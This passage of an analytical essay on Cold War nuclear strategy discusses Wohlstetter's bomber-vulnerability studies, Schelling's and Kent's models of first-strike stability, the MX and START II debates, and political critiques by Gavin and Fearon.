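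The team soon had to consider missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences planned for the bombers would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with almost no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) then recommended about fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, faster evacuation, spare airfields and shelters, which together would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The report argued that a large but unprotected force would invite attack, because the Soviet Union could win only by striking first. It took no position on how many bombers the country needed.

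Zarate and Sokolski also connect this work with the missile silo. Engineers had believed that a structure could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch. Paul Weidlinger, working with Wohlstetter's team, designed an underground silo that could withstand 200.

### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter's 1958 essay argued against the belief that two states with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Even then, Rovere wrote, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters so strong that only a missile crater could destroy them, each would have about one chance in a million of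 surviving. An attacker who divided his missiles equally could fire 1,000 at each shelter, and each missile would need only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the shelter to produce those odds.

In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force has six hurdles to clear. It must

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
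5. get through the enemy's fighters and missile defences; and
6. destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Failure at any one of these hurdles would prevent retaliation. For example, if 1,000 weapons each had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about 330 would destroy their targets. The real result could be much worse, because the loss of a command centre might stop hundreds of weapons at once.

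Peacetime operation is a hurdle because the measures that protect weapons can also make them costly or dangerous to keep. Trucks carrying missiles around European roads would be hard to hit, but they would raise the risk of accidents and alarm the governments whose roads they used. Wohlstetter found from testimony to Congress that American bombers averaged 31 flying hours in a month of 732, or about 4 per cent, although many people believed that a third of them were always in the air and ready to fight. Even that figure included planes flying with no bombs and half-empty tanks. Keeping a third of the force in the air would have been extremely expensive.

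Spreading aircraft over more bases helped them survive, but only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. One Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one, which implies around three missiles per squadron. He expected dispersed missiles in shelters to do well at surviving an attack, and submarines to have a particular advantage.

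Submarines and airborne bombers had more trouble receiving orders. An enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that sent the orders, a weakness that also features in current worries about AI. Under the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, bombers could take off on a serious but uncertain warning and would turn back unless they received a further order to attack, so a bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would come home. In Schelling's warning model, a more sensitive system produces more mistaken attacks. Fail-safe weakens that connection because a government can launch its bombers on doubtful evidence to protect them without starting a war. The procedure does less to reassure an enemy who sees the bombers take off.

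Wohlstetter expected most American bombers to lack the range to do without overseas airfields into the early 1960s, if only for a stop on the way home. Features that helped bombers or missiles survive could also make them less effective once they reached Soviet territory. For example, designers had kept the Minuteman and Polaris missiles small so that the military could disperse or hide them, but this left less room for decoys, and the missiles carried smaller warheads with poor accuracy.

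That mattered because shelters could greatly increase the number of warheads needed. Wohlstetter considered an attack on a city of 900,000 people spread over 40 square miles, using half-megaton weapons with an average accuracy of two miles. Five weapons would kill half the population if people had no shelters. About 60 would be needed if everyone had a shelter able to withstand 100 pounds per square inch, and more than 1,000 might be needed if the shelters were deep in rock. Neither superpower ever built such shelters for most of its city dwellers, so the higher figures have little bearing on what retaliation would have required.

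### Missiles that could strike first but not second

After Sputnik, the United States arranged to station Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. The missiles had a range of about 1,500 miles, so they had to be close to the Soviet Union. Supporters saw them as a natural answer to Soviet rockets. Wohlstetter thought these supporters confused matching the enemy's weapons with being able to retaliate, and he expected a surprise attack to destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them.

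At such short range, the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power as it could against the United States, with more than twice the accuracy. Crews could not keep liquid oxygen in the missiles for long, so the missiles would be less ready than bombers on alert, and a countdown could easily be interrupted. According to press reports, the sites would have no bomb-resistant shelters. Where two governments shared control, both would have to agree at very short notice to launch, and they could not reliably recall a missile.

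The same missiles would be formidable in a surprise attack on unprotected Soviet forces, and Soviet leaders might reasonably conclude that the missiles were meant for such an attack. Wohlstetter warned that a force able to strike first but unable to retaliate would tend "to provoke rather than to deter general war". Two years later, Ellsberg expressed this reasoning as a formula in his argument against missiles at exposed European sites.

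Smith (1959), an American general, disagreed. In *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, he argued that missiles on advanced bases were a real threat that the enemy would have to destroy before launching an all-out attack. Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that he considered such bases indispensable and had discussed only their use in supporting nuclear retaliation. He had also accepted that attacking several countries would be a graver decision for an enemy than attacking one. But Smith's argument does not show that the missiles would be any better at retaliating. If an enemy must destroy them before an all-out attack and can do so easily, they give the enemy a reason to strike early.

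### When striking first looks like the smaller risk

Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. A Soviet leader in a crisis would compare a first strike with what he expected to happen if he waited, not with ordinary peace. He might expect a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe that could spread to the Soviet Union, or an American attack. If American forces were vulnerable enough, striking first could be "the smaller risk". In Schelling's game, if the value of waiting falls from 1 to 0.6, the risk of enemy attack that justifies striking falls from one half to one sixth.

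Only the fear of an American attack is reciprocal fear in Schelling's sense. A leader facing defeat or revolt might strike first even if he was sure the United States had no plans to attack.

The argument also requires that the attacker expect to survive in tolerable shape. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered well from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He thought that in some plausible circumstances Soviet leaders might be confident of losing considerably fewer in a nuclear war. This is the weakest part of his case, because an invader imposed those earlier losses over four years, and leaders who endured them would not necessarily choose to risk similar losses in a day.

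RAND's 1956 report had offered a different historical example. In November 1941, American staff officers thought the risks would deter Japan from going to war. Japanese planners had been discussing for months whether an attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success. Most leaned towards 40, and Japan attacked anyway. This is good evidence that governments will take large gambles when they dislike the alternatives. But Soviet leaders would have had to expect to lose their cities within hours of a failed attack, which Japan's leaders did not.

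### The case that deterrence was easy

Wohlstetter was arguing against distinguished opponents. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prizewinner who had worked on military operations during the war, wrote in 1956 that most people believed air power had abolished world war. If so, he said, the urgent question was how little effort it would take to keep it abolished. George Kennan, the American diplomat, called his country's concern about surprise attack obsessive. The French general Pierre Gallois argued that a few bombs and a few means of delivering them were enough to protect a threatened state. In his example, an attacker would need 5,000 to 25,000 missiles to destroy a defender's 400 underground launching sites, and would then die from the fallout of his own weapons.

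Wohlstetter had good answers to some of this. Blackett had thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile, and he was soon proved wrong. Gallois had not said how accurate the attacking missiles were or how strong the launching sites would be, although his totals depended on both. France was also close enough for the Soviet Union to use its more accurate weapons. Wohlstetter estimated that long-lived fallout might cause 20,000 extra deaths a year in a country of 200 million. That would be a calamity, but on a far smaller scale than the tens of millions of deaths Gallois had in mind.

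A stronger version of their argument does not depend on Gallois's figures. An attacker has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons at the first attempt, without ever having fully rehearsed the operation. If he makes a few mistakes, he could lose his largest cities. Wohlstetter replied that the defender faces more uncertainty, because the attacker can study the defender's weaknesses and choose when to strike. But the attacker also has to rely on his own missiles, and Wohlstetter himself described how badly Americans had misjudged theirs. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957, and early claims about performance had nearly always been too hopeful. Soviet planners had reason to be just as wary of their own engineers' promises.

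### What the missile gap changes

In 1958 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. This expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for such missiles, which was fewer than the United States had.

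This correction means that Wohlstetter's most alarming forecast was wrong. He had warned that at critical points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack, but in the early part of the decade the Soviet Union had far too few missiles to disarm it. RAND had tried to be cautious in 1956 by assuming that Soviet forces were smaller than Air Force intelligence estimated, but this gave limited protection if the intelligence was badly wrong. The Soviet Union did build a large missile force later in the decade, but by then the United States had many missiles in silos and submarines. The outcome would look the same whether the protective measures worked or deterrence was easier than Wohlstetter thought.

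Wohlstetter's distinction between striking first and striking back did not depend on the number of Soviet missiles. It also gave little support to a race to build more weapons, although some of his admirers used it to argue for one. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the shorter version of his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) with a note in which the editor insisted that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming". RAND's report had instead recommended spending about 5 per cent on protection, whatever the size of the force. Without a missile gap, the United States had much less reason to build more weapons, but it still had to protect its existing ones.

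The correction also shows that Soviet leaders in 1961 had better grounds than American ones for fearing a disarming strike. Their couple of dozen missiles on exposed launchers were the sort of force Wohlstetter considered unstable. By his reasoning, Soviet fear of a strike was dangerous for the United States too.

### Parked bombers in June 2025

Ukraine provided a recent test of how vulnerable parked aircraft are. Its security service smuggled small explosive drones into Russia on trucks and launched them near several air bases on 1 June 2025. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. A few days later, American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed.

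Kristensen and Korda's figures show a drop of about seven in Russia's long-range bombers, which fits the American estimate better than the Ukrainian claim. The figures leave out the shorter-range Tu-22M3s, some of which the drones also destroyed. Russia no longer builds the types of bomber it lost, so it cannot easily replace them. The attacker spent far less than the defender lost, as with Wohlstetter's squadron and missile.

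The air-base study relied on distance and radar to give crews time to get their bombers away. Neither helped at Belaya, because the drones took off near the base. The attack supports Wohlstetter's view that a state must keep revising its protection as methods of attack change. It also shows a limit of the remedy he proposed in 1954.

The drone attack is much weaker evidence that anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Seven bombers are about 1 per cent of Russia's roughly 600 long-range bombers and launchers for long-range missiles, and the drones did not hit its silos, mobile missiles or submarines. Russia also probably did not have the bombers ready to escape a nuclear attack. A similar surprise would have been far more serious for the United States in the early 1950s, when it relied on bombers for almost all its ability to retaliate.

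## Crisis stability and arms-race stability: two aims that can conflict

Wohlstetter mainly wanted to protect the bombers the United States already had. A state can also make itself harder to disarm by building more weapons, or new kinds that are harder to find. This may weaken the enemy's temptation to strike first, but it may also lead the enemy to build more weapons. Strategists therefore distinguish crisis stability, in which neither side is much tempted to strike first, from arms-race stability, in which neither side has a strong incentive to enlarge or improve its forces in response to the other. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means both together.

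### How "strategic stability" acquired several meanings

Just before the Geneva conference on surprise attack, a classified American paper, *Stability* (1958), proposed stability as a criterion for judging inspection schemes. It warned that stability would decline as intercontinental missiles improved, unless states made their bases harder to destroy. Fewer than 100 next-generation Soviet missiles could permanently ruin the United States if they got through. The paper concluded that, without almost perfect controls or effective missile defences, the best stability available was "based on fear of mutual annihilation".

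Washington and Moscow adopted this view gradually. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes how mutual vulnerability, in which both states have a second-strike capability, became the standard for judging weapons. By this standard, inaccurate long-range missiles that could hit only cities were stabilising, while missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles were destabilising. According to McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name*, the two governments first agreed on a use of the term "strategic stability" in a joint statement of June 1990, which tied it closely to removing the incentive for a first strike.

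The agreement on meaning did not last. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cites three current uses identified by Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative at the New START talks. The narrowest means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the broadest means peaceful and harmonious relations in a region or the world. American officials mostly use the narrow sense but rarely define it. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them.

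Russian usage is wider. Russia's 2010 military doctrine listed attempts to destabilise states and regions and to undermine strategic stability as a single danger. McDowell thinks this probably referred to the uprisings that had weakened Russian influence in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. But in the same doctrine Russia also complained about missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which fit the narrow meaning well because they could threaten its ability to retaliate. In 2011 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, added imbalances in conventional arms to the list. By 2016 Russian documents also linked stability to the political use of information technology.

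Acton found a debate in China over whether the concept applied to relations with the United States. Many Chinese writers considered balance and symmetry essential to it, and the United States was much stronger than China. Chinese officials still use the term, and in May 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a joint statement with Russia on "global strategic stability". Global Times' *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) reported that the statement called on nuclear-armed states to give up zero-sum games and settle their concerns through equal dialogue. Nobody could test a missile deployment against such a standard. These broad meanings also let a government call almost any policy it dislikes destabilising.

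Acton argues for returning to a narrow definition of stability, in which two states are in a stable relationship if neither has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. On this definition, crisis instability and arms-race instability both come from that fear and differ in how quickly a state acts on it. A frightened state can fire its weapons within minutes, put them on higher alert within days, move them to new positions within months, or build more over several years.

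Crisis instability and arms-race instability may need different remedies even when they have the same cause. In early 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that during the previous summer's Berlin crisis American officials had studied a plan for a first strike. Acton thinks the news helped persuade him to send medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Khrushchev's attempt to correct a real weakness in Soviet forces led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

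### Why fewer missiles can make a first strike easier

Schelling used a simple calculation to test the idea that smaller arsenals are safer. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to be sure of deterring it, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one missile on the ground. One shot at each missile leaves half of them, two leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth. The table shows how many missiles the attacker needs to reduce the defender to 100, and the attacker needs slightly more to go below that.

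| Defender's missiles | Number to destroy | Shots at each missile | Attacker's missiles | Attacker's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 300 | 2 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | 700 | 3 | 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

If both sides have 800 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them still leaves the defender with 400, four times the 100 it needs. If a treaty cuts both sides to 150, the same attack leaves only 75, which is too few. The cuts are equal, but they allow each side to disarm the other by striking first, which neither could do before.

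Cheating also matters more at low numbers. Under a limit of 200 missiles, a state can push its enemy below the safe level by hiding a few dozen extra, but under a limit of 800 it would have to hide 1,600, which would be hard and very expensive. Schelling thought that two states with large forces could therefore worry less about small changes in the balance.

He assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which missiles it has already destroyed. An attacker that could check after each round would aim only at the survivors. Against 800 missiles, it would fire 800 shots, then 400, then 200, for a total of 1,400 instead of 2,400. Good reconnaissance during an attack would therefore remove much of the safety that large numbers provide.

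Moving from small forces to large ones is also a problem. If one side reaches 800 missiles while the other still has 200, it can fire four at each of them and expect about 12 to survive. The weaker side would have good reason to fear a first strike during those years, even if its rival was building only for safety. Schelling called his example much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. But it does show that crisis stability and disarmament can conflict, so a proposed limit has to be judged by its effect on the forces that would survive a first strike.

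### Weapons for striking first and weapons for striking back

How much would survive depends on the kind of weapon as well as the number. In Schelling's account, the ideal weapon for striking back is a well-hidden missile with a very dirty warhead. It could kill most of the people in a country but is too inaccurate to destroy protected missiles, so its owner can wait. Weapons too exposed to survive an attack, such as the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, are suited only to striking first. So are weapons built only to destroy enemy missiles before launch, because they would be nearly useless once those missiles had been fired. Owning such weapons is "a tacit declaration to the enemy that one expects to strike first".

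Most weapons fall in between. Schelling warned that if governments banned everything that could damage the other side's forces, they might not have enough left to retaliate with. He suggested banning the most exposed weapons first. Limits on where missiles may be placed could also help, because missiles fired from farther away were less likely to hit an underground shelter.

Schelling compared this reliance on threatening civilians to the old practice of exchanging hostages to guarantee a promise. He accepted that the same logic would favour making retaliatory weapons even deadlier.

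Hidden missile submarines make both sides safer, but the US Navy was urgently trying to find the Soviet ones. Schelling thought it had to try, because the Soviet Union might discover a method first, and because the research would help American submarines stay hidden. He also thought Americans should hope that no such method existed, so that neither side could find the other's submarines.

Soviet officials watching this research could not know that some Americans hoped it would fail. It might well have looked to them like preparation for a disarming strike. Research that each side regards as a precaution can thus feed an arms race even before it produces a working weapon.

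Inspection raises a similar difficulty. Inspectors make an arms agreement easier to trust, but they can also reveal the location of hidden weapons, which survive only because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once put a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet out of action. If inspectors report such an accident the same day, the enemy knows he has a few days to attack, whereas knowing only that such accidents happen from time to time does little harm.

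### How multiple warheads worked against both aims

In Schelling's calculation, an attacker uses at least one missile for each missile it destroys. This stopped being true in the 1970s, when first the United States and then the Soviet Union put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Suppose, for example, that an attacker aims two warheads at each silo and that each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Both fail only 4 per cent of the time, so the attack destroys 96 per cent of its targets. If each attacking missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs two missiles per silo and destroys 0.48 missiles for each one it uses. If each carries ten, one missile can attack five silos and destroys 4.8 missiles on average.

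If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, an attacker that fires all 100 can destroy 48, leaving itself with none and its victim with 52. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs to fire only 20 to destroy 96. It keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, while the victim has four missiles with 40 warheads. Forty warheads could still devastate a country, and the victim might also have submarines, so even this attack would be a terrible gamble. But striking first would leave a side far better off than waiting to be struck, and both sides would know this before the crisis began.

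Multiple warheads also encourage an arms race. In Schelling's example, a worried state could make itself safer by adding missiles. When missiles carry many warheads, the defender must build a missile and a shelter for each silo it adds, while the attacker needs two more warheads, or a fifth of a missile, to target it. The defender may therefore decide it is cheaper to put more warheads on its own missiles, which gives its enemy the same worry.

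By the early 1980s the American Minuteman missiles, in about 1,000 silos, faced this problem. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general and later RAND analyst, gives figures for Soviet forces in mid-1983 in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, each counted as carrying ten warheads under the arms-control rules of the time. It needed only 200 of them to aim two warheads at every Minuteman silo.

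The United States responded with the MX, a missile with ten warheads accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, but the government spent years trying to decide where to put it. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. Attacking each shelter with two warheads would take 9,200 warheads. According to Kent's memoir, all Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles together carried about 5,700 in 1983.

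The shelters would have made a first strike less attractive, but only as long as the number of Soviet warheads stayed limited. If the Soviet Union added warheads, the United States would have to add shelters. The plan also faced Schelling's difficulty with inspection, because it had to let Soviet satellites confirm that there were only 200 missiles without revealing which shelters held them.

Many people in the two states opposed the plan, and President Ronald Reagan cancelled it in 1981. His administration then proposed to put 100 missiles so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy or deflect those coming behind. Congress refused to pay for this. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended placing 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a small missile with a single warhead for the longer term. It argued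 that vulnerable silos were tolerable because the Soviet Union could not destroy the bombers and submarines at the same moment. The United States put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos and never deployed the small missile.

The commission had a reasonable case that the United States could still retaliate. But a silo holding ten accurate warheads was a tempting target because two warheads could destroy it. The ten warheads were also alarming to the Soviet Union, since a Soviet planner could see no obvious use for them except in a first strike. The search for a way to protect American missiles ended up putting more valuable warheads in the same vulnerable silos.

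Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin tried to deal with the cause in START II, which they signed in January 1993. The treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles while allowing them on submarines. This would have made silos poor targets, because an attacker would use two warheads to destroy one. The ban was harder on Russia, which kept a larger share of its warheads on land and would have had to build many new missiles to reach the number of warheads the treaty allowed.

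The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000, on the condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences stayed in force. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect. Russia still has multiple warheads on many of its land-based missiles.

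By 2014, the United States had unilaterally reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each. Acton notes that the 2010 nuclear review recommended this to weaken the incentive for either side to strike first. The change gave an attacker less to gain from hitting American silos, whether or not Russia did the same. American missiles also threatened fewer Russian ones, so the change helped both crisis stability and arms-race stability. However, it is easy to reverse because the United States kept the means to put the extra warheads back.

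### An index of the temptation to strike first

Kent objected that American analysts judged deterrence by comparing what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with what it would suffer if it stayed at peace. It would suffer nothing at peace, so deterrence always looked strong. Like Wohlstetter, Kent thought that leaders in a crisis might instead weigh a first strike against the danger of waiting, and he applied this to both sides. He and his RAND colleagues Randall DeValk and David Thaler set out to measure how much each side would gain by striking first.

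In the 1989 RAND report *First-Strike Stability*, Kent and Thaler use "first-strike stability" in a narrower sense than crisis stability. Their definition, as Kurita quotes it, requires that neither leader see the other as "pressured by the posture of forces to strike first in a crisis". Emotion, misperception and bad information also affect crisis stability, but their index leaves these out because Kent did not believe anyone could quantify them.

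The calculation begins with one side attacking the other's forces, starting with the most rewarding targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then moving on to missiles in silos. The analysts count the weapons each side has left and estimate how much damage those weapons could do to what the other side values. For the Soviet Union, the valued targets were its population, war industries, leadership, and forces for fighting beyond its borders. Each additional weapon does less damage as the best targets run out. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American targets were closer together.

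According to Kent's memoir, the cost of a nuclear war to side A is

C(A) = D(A) + λ[1 − D(B)],

where D(A) is the share of A's valued assets destroyed, D(B) is the share of B's destroyed, and λ is the weight A gives to damage it fails to inflict. Kent set λ at 0.3, on the view that each side cares more about protecting itself than about hurting the other. If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index then compares the cost of going first with the cost of going second:

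index = (US cost if first ÷ US cost if second) × (Soviet cost if first ÷ Soviet cost if second).

An index of 1 means neither side gains anything by going first, while an index near 0 means at least one side could avoid nearly all the cost by going first. The following invented example uses two identical states, first with vulnerable forces and then with protected ones.

| | Vulnerable forces | Protected forces |
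|---|---|---|
| Damage suffered by the side that strikes first | 40% | 80% |
| Damage suffered by the side struck first | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of going first | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Cost of going second | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| First cost divided by second cost | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Index | 0.16 | 0.75 |

If peace involves no loss, each ratio equals Ellsberg's critical risk, the probability of an enemy attack above which a government would strike first. That threshold is 40 per cent with the vulnerable forces and 86 per cent with the protected ones. The index multiplies the two governments' critical risks together.

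### What the analysts found

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that in the late 1980s neither superpower was likely to see much advantage in striking first, because enough weapons would survive on each side, even at ordinary levels of alert, to make retaliation devastating. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more than the total. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, again judged the balance robust, though they expected competitive deployment of nationwide missile defences to weaken it.

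These calculations, based on the actual forces, supported Schelling's argument. Kent warned that a treaty could make a first strike more attractive if it reduced the number of missile submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea. A ban on mobile land-based missiles could do similar harm. His team also found, but chose not to emphasise, that some cheating on arms treaties could make both sides safer. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but did not know where they were, neither could hope to destroy them. The same cheating would also do great damage to trust, which the index does not measure.

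Kent also challenged the common belief that putting nuclear forces on alert brings war closer. An alert sends submarines to sea and gets bombers ready to leave, so an enemy has less to gain by striking. He wanted leaders on both sides to regard early alerts as stabilising. Some alerts have passed without harm. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

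But Acton points out that alerts can also send a threatening signal that a leader does not intend, and that dispersing mobile weapons makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* similarly notes that routine military preparations can work against the political steps leaders are taking to avoid war. Kent's argument is strongest for the kind of forces he preferred, which are already hard to find in peacetime and so need no visible preparation.

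Governments made little use of the index. Kent recalled that in about 1985 American officials criticised one of his arms-control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. That was the whole purpose of the proposal, and the officials removed the criticism only after Kent protested. Their objection had some basis, however. A government that wants to limit the damage from a nuclear war, or to protect allies by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, needs some ability to destroy the enemy's forces, and the index falls as that ability grows. Kent acknowledged this conflict and thought policymakers had to weigh the aims against each other.

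### What the index leaves out

Some of the index's numbers are assumed rather than measured. The figure of 0.3 for how much Soviet leaders cared about damage they failed to inflict is an American guess. In the example above, changing it to 0 raises the index for the vulnerable forces from 0.16 to 0.20, and changing it to 1 lowers the index to 0.11. The protected forces still score much better either way, so the choice matters little for comparing two postures. It matters more for judging whether a score of 0.5 is safe. Kent said he normally used the index only for comparisons. His verdict that the balance was robust therefore has to rest on the number of surviving weapons, for which there was better evidence.

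The way the formula treats damage is more doubtful. It counts losing 40 per cent of a country instead of 80 per cent as a large gain from striking first. A leader might see either loss as the end of his country. Striking first would then gain him almost nothing, and the index would understate stability. Because the index multiplies the two sides' ratios, it also doesn't show which side is tempted to strike first. Ratios of 0.4 and 1 give the same index as two ratios of about 0.63, although only one side is tempted in the first case and both are in the second.

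The index leaves out politics. It measures how much fear it would take to make a first strike look worthwhile, but not how much fear there is. Britain and France could have very vulnerable forces and a low index between them without any danger of war. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) approached the same subject by modelling how leaders decide.

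Acton thinks these faults count against the models but not against the idea of crisis stability, since nobody claimed that vulnerable missiles cause wars between states with nothing to fight about. He faults the Cold War analysts for concentrating on one enormous attack against the enemy's forces. He thinks a state that fears losing its weapons is much more likely to use one or two of them to frighten its opponent into backing down than to launch such an attack. In 2013 he thought that only Russia came close to being able to launch the larger attack against the United States.

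## The objection that politics matters more than weapons

Acton defends crisis stability by saying that nobody thinks vulnerable missiles cause wars between states with nothing to fight about. This concedes that a war needs a dispute, so governments might do better to settle the dispute and worry less about the missiles. The historian Francis Gavin makes this case in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, drawing on the work of another historian, Marc Trachtenberg. Other critics accept that weapons matter but doubt that crisis stability should be the aim. Some think it conflicts with protecting allies, and others think an effective first-strike force stops enemies from starting a war.

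### Wars grow out of political disputes

Schelling and his colleagues based much of their picture of how wars start on 1914 and 1941, and Gavin thinks they misread both. Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, whereas in the popular version mobilisation timetables forced governments into a war that none of them wanted. Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but Washington had already demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. Trachtenberg advises asking what statesmen should have done politically, during such a crisis and in the years before it.

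Gavin also doubts that arms races cause wars. The most intense race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, never led to war between the two countries. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), the British-born strategist Colin Gray questioned whether the superpowers were even responding to each other's weapons. He observed that Soviet programmes followed the five-year cycle of the planned economy and reflected the overall size of the American defence effort more than any particular American missile. He traced the rivalry to geopolitics and ideology, and criticised Western arms controllers for treating weapons as a separate system they could manage with little reference to politics.

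Gavin's best evidence is the history of détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers. In 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, the two sides reached a tacit bargain over Europe. The United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. The 1972 treaties limiting missile defences and long-range missiles codified mutual vulnerability, but détente weakened afterwards. Both sides kept to the numerical limits while spending heavily on better weapons. One of these, the Soviet SS-20 missile aimed at Western Europe, was mobile and so met a standard of stability that American negotiators had proposed. Its deployment still helped bring on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

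Gavin claims only that relations depended far more on politics than on the nuclear balance, not that the treaties caused the decline. He is persuasive, but crisis stability concerns what happens after relations have gone wrong. The Berlin and Cuban crises came when Soviet missiles were few and exposed. The hostility of the early 1980s was also severe, but by then both sides could retaliate, and it ended without war. This fits the view that secure forces make bad relations less dangerous, but also the view that neither government ever wanted anything badly enough to fight a nuclear war for it.

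Gray's evidence bears mainly on arms-race stability. A Soviet missile built to fulfil a five-year plan threatened American silos just as much as one built in response to the MX.

### How a first-strike advantage can block a settlement

Political disputes and vulnerable weapons can also make each other worse. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon reasons that because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it if neither can trust the other to keep it. A first-strike advantage can create this problem even if each side knows exactly what the other wants.

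In his model, states A and B divide something worth 1 to each of them, and A's share is x. The winner of a war takes everything. A's chance of winning is p₁ if it attacks first and p₂ if B does, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. A has no reason to attack if x is greater than p₁ − c_A. B has no reason to attack if its own share, 1 − x, is greater than 1 − p₂ − c_B. A settlement therefore holds without outside enforcement only if

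p₁ − c_A < x < p₂ + c_B.

The following invented example uses two equally strong states, each of which would lose 0.2 in a war.

| First-strike advantage | A's chance of winning if it attacks | A's chance of winning if B attacks | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Large | 75% | 25% | None |

With the large advantage, A attacks unless it gets at least 0.55, and B attacks unless A gets 0.45 or less. An even split would give each side 0.5, while a war in which both attack at once would be worth only 0.3. Both would be better off with the split, but neither could rely on the other to respect it.

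Peace also depends on how the states can divide the disputed prize. Suppose the only practical settlements give A either one third or two thirds of it. Either settlement would keep the peace if neither side gained by going first, but both would fail with even the moderate advantage. If the states could divide the prize in any proportion, some divisions would still keep the peace with that advantage.

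A first-strike advantage also makes it harder to bargain honestly. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan might have gained concessions by showing how it planned to fight, but revealing the plan would have put it at risk.

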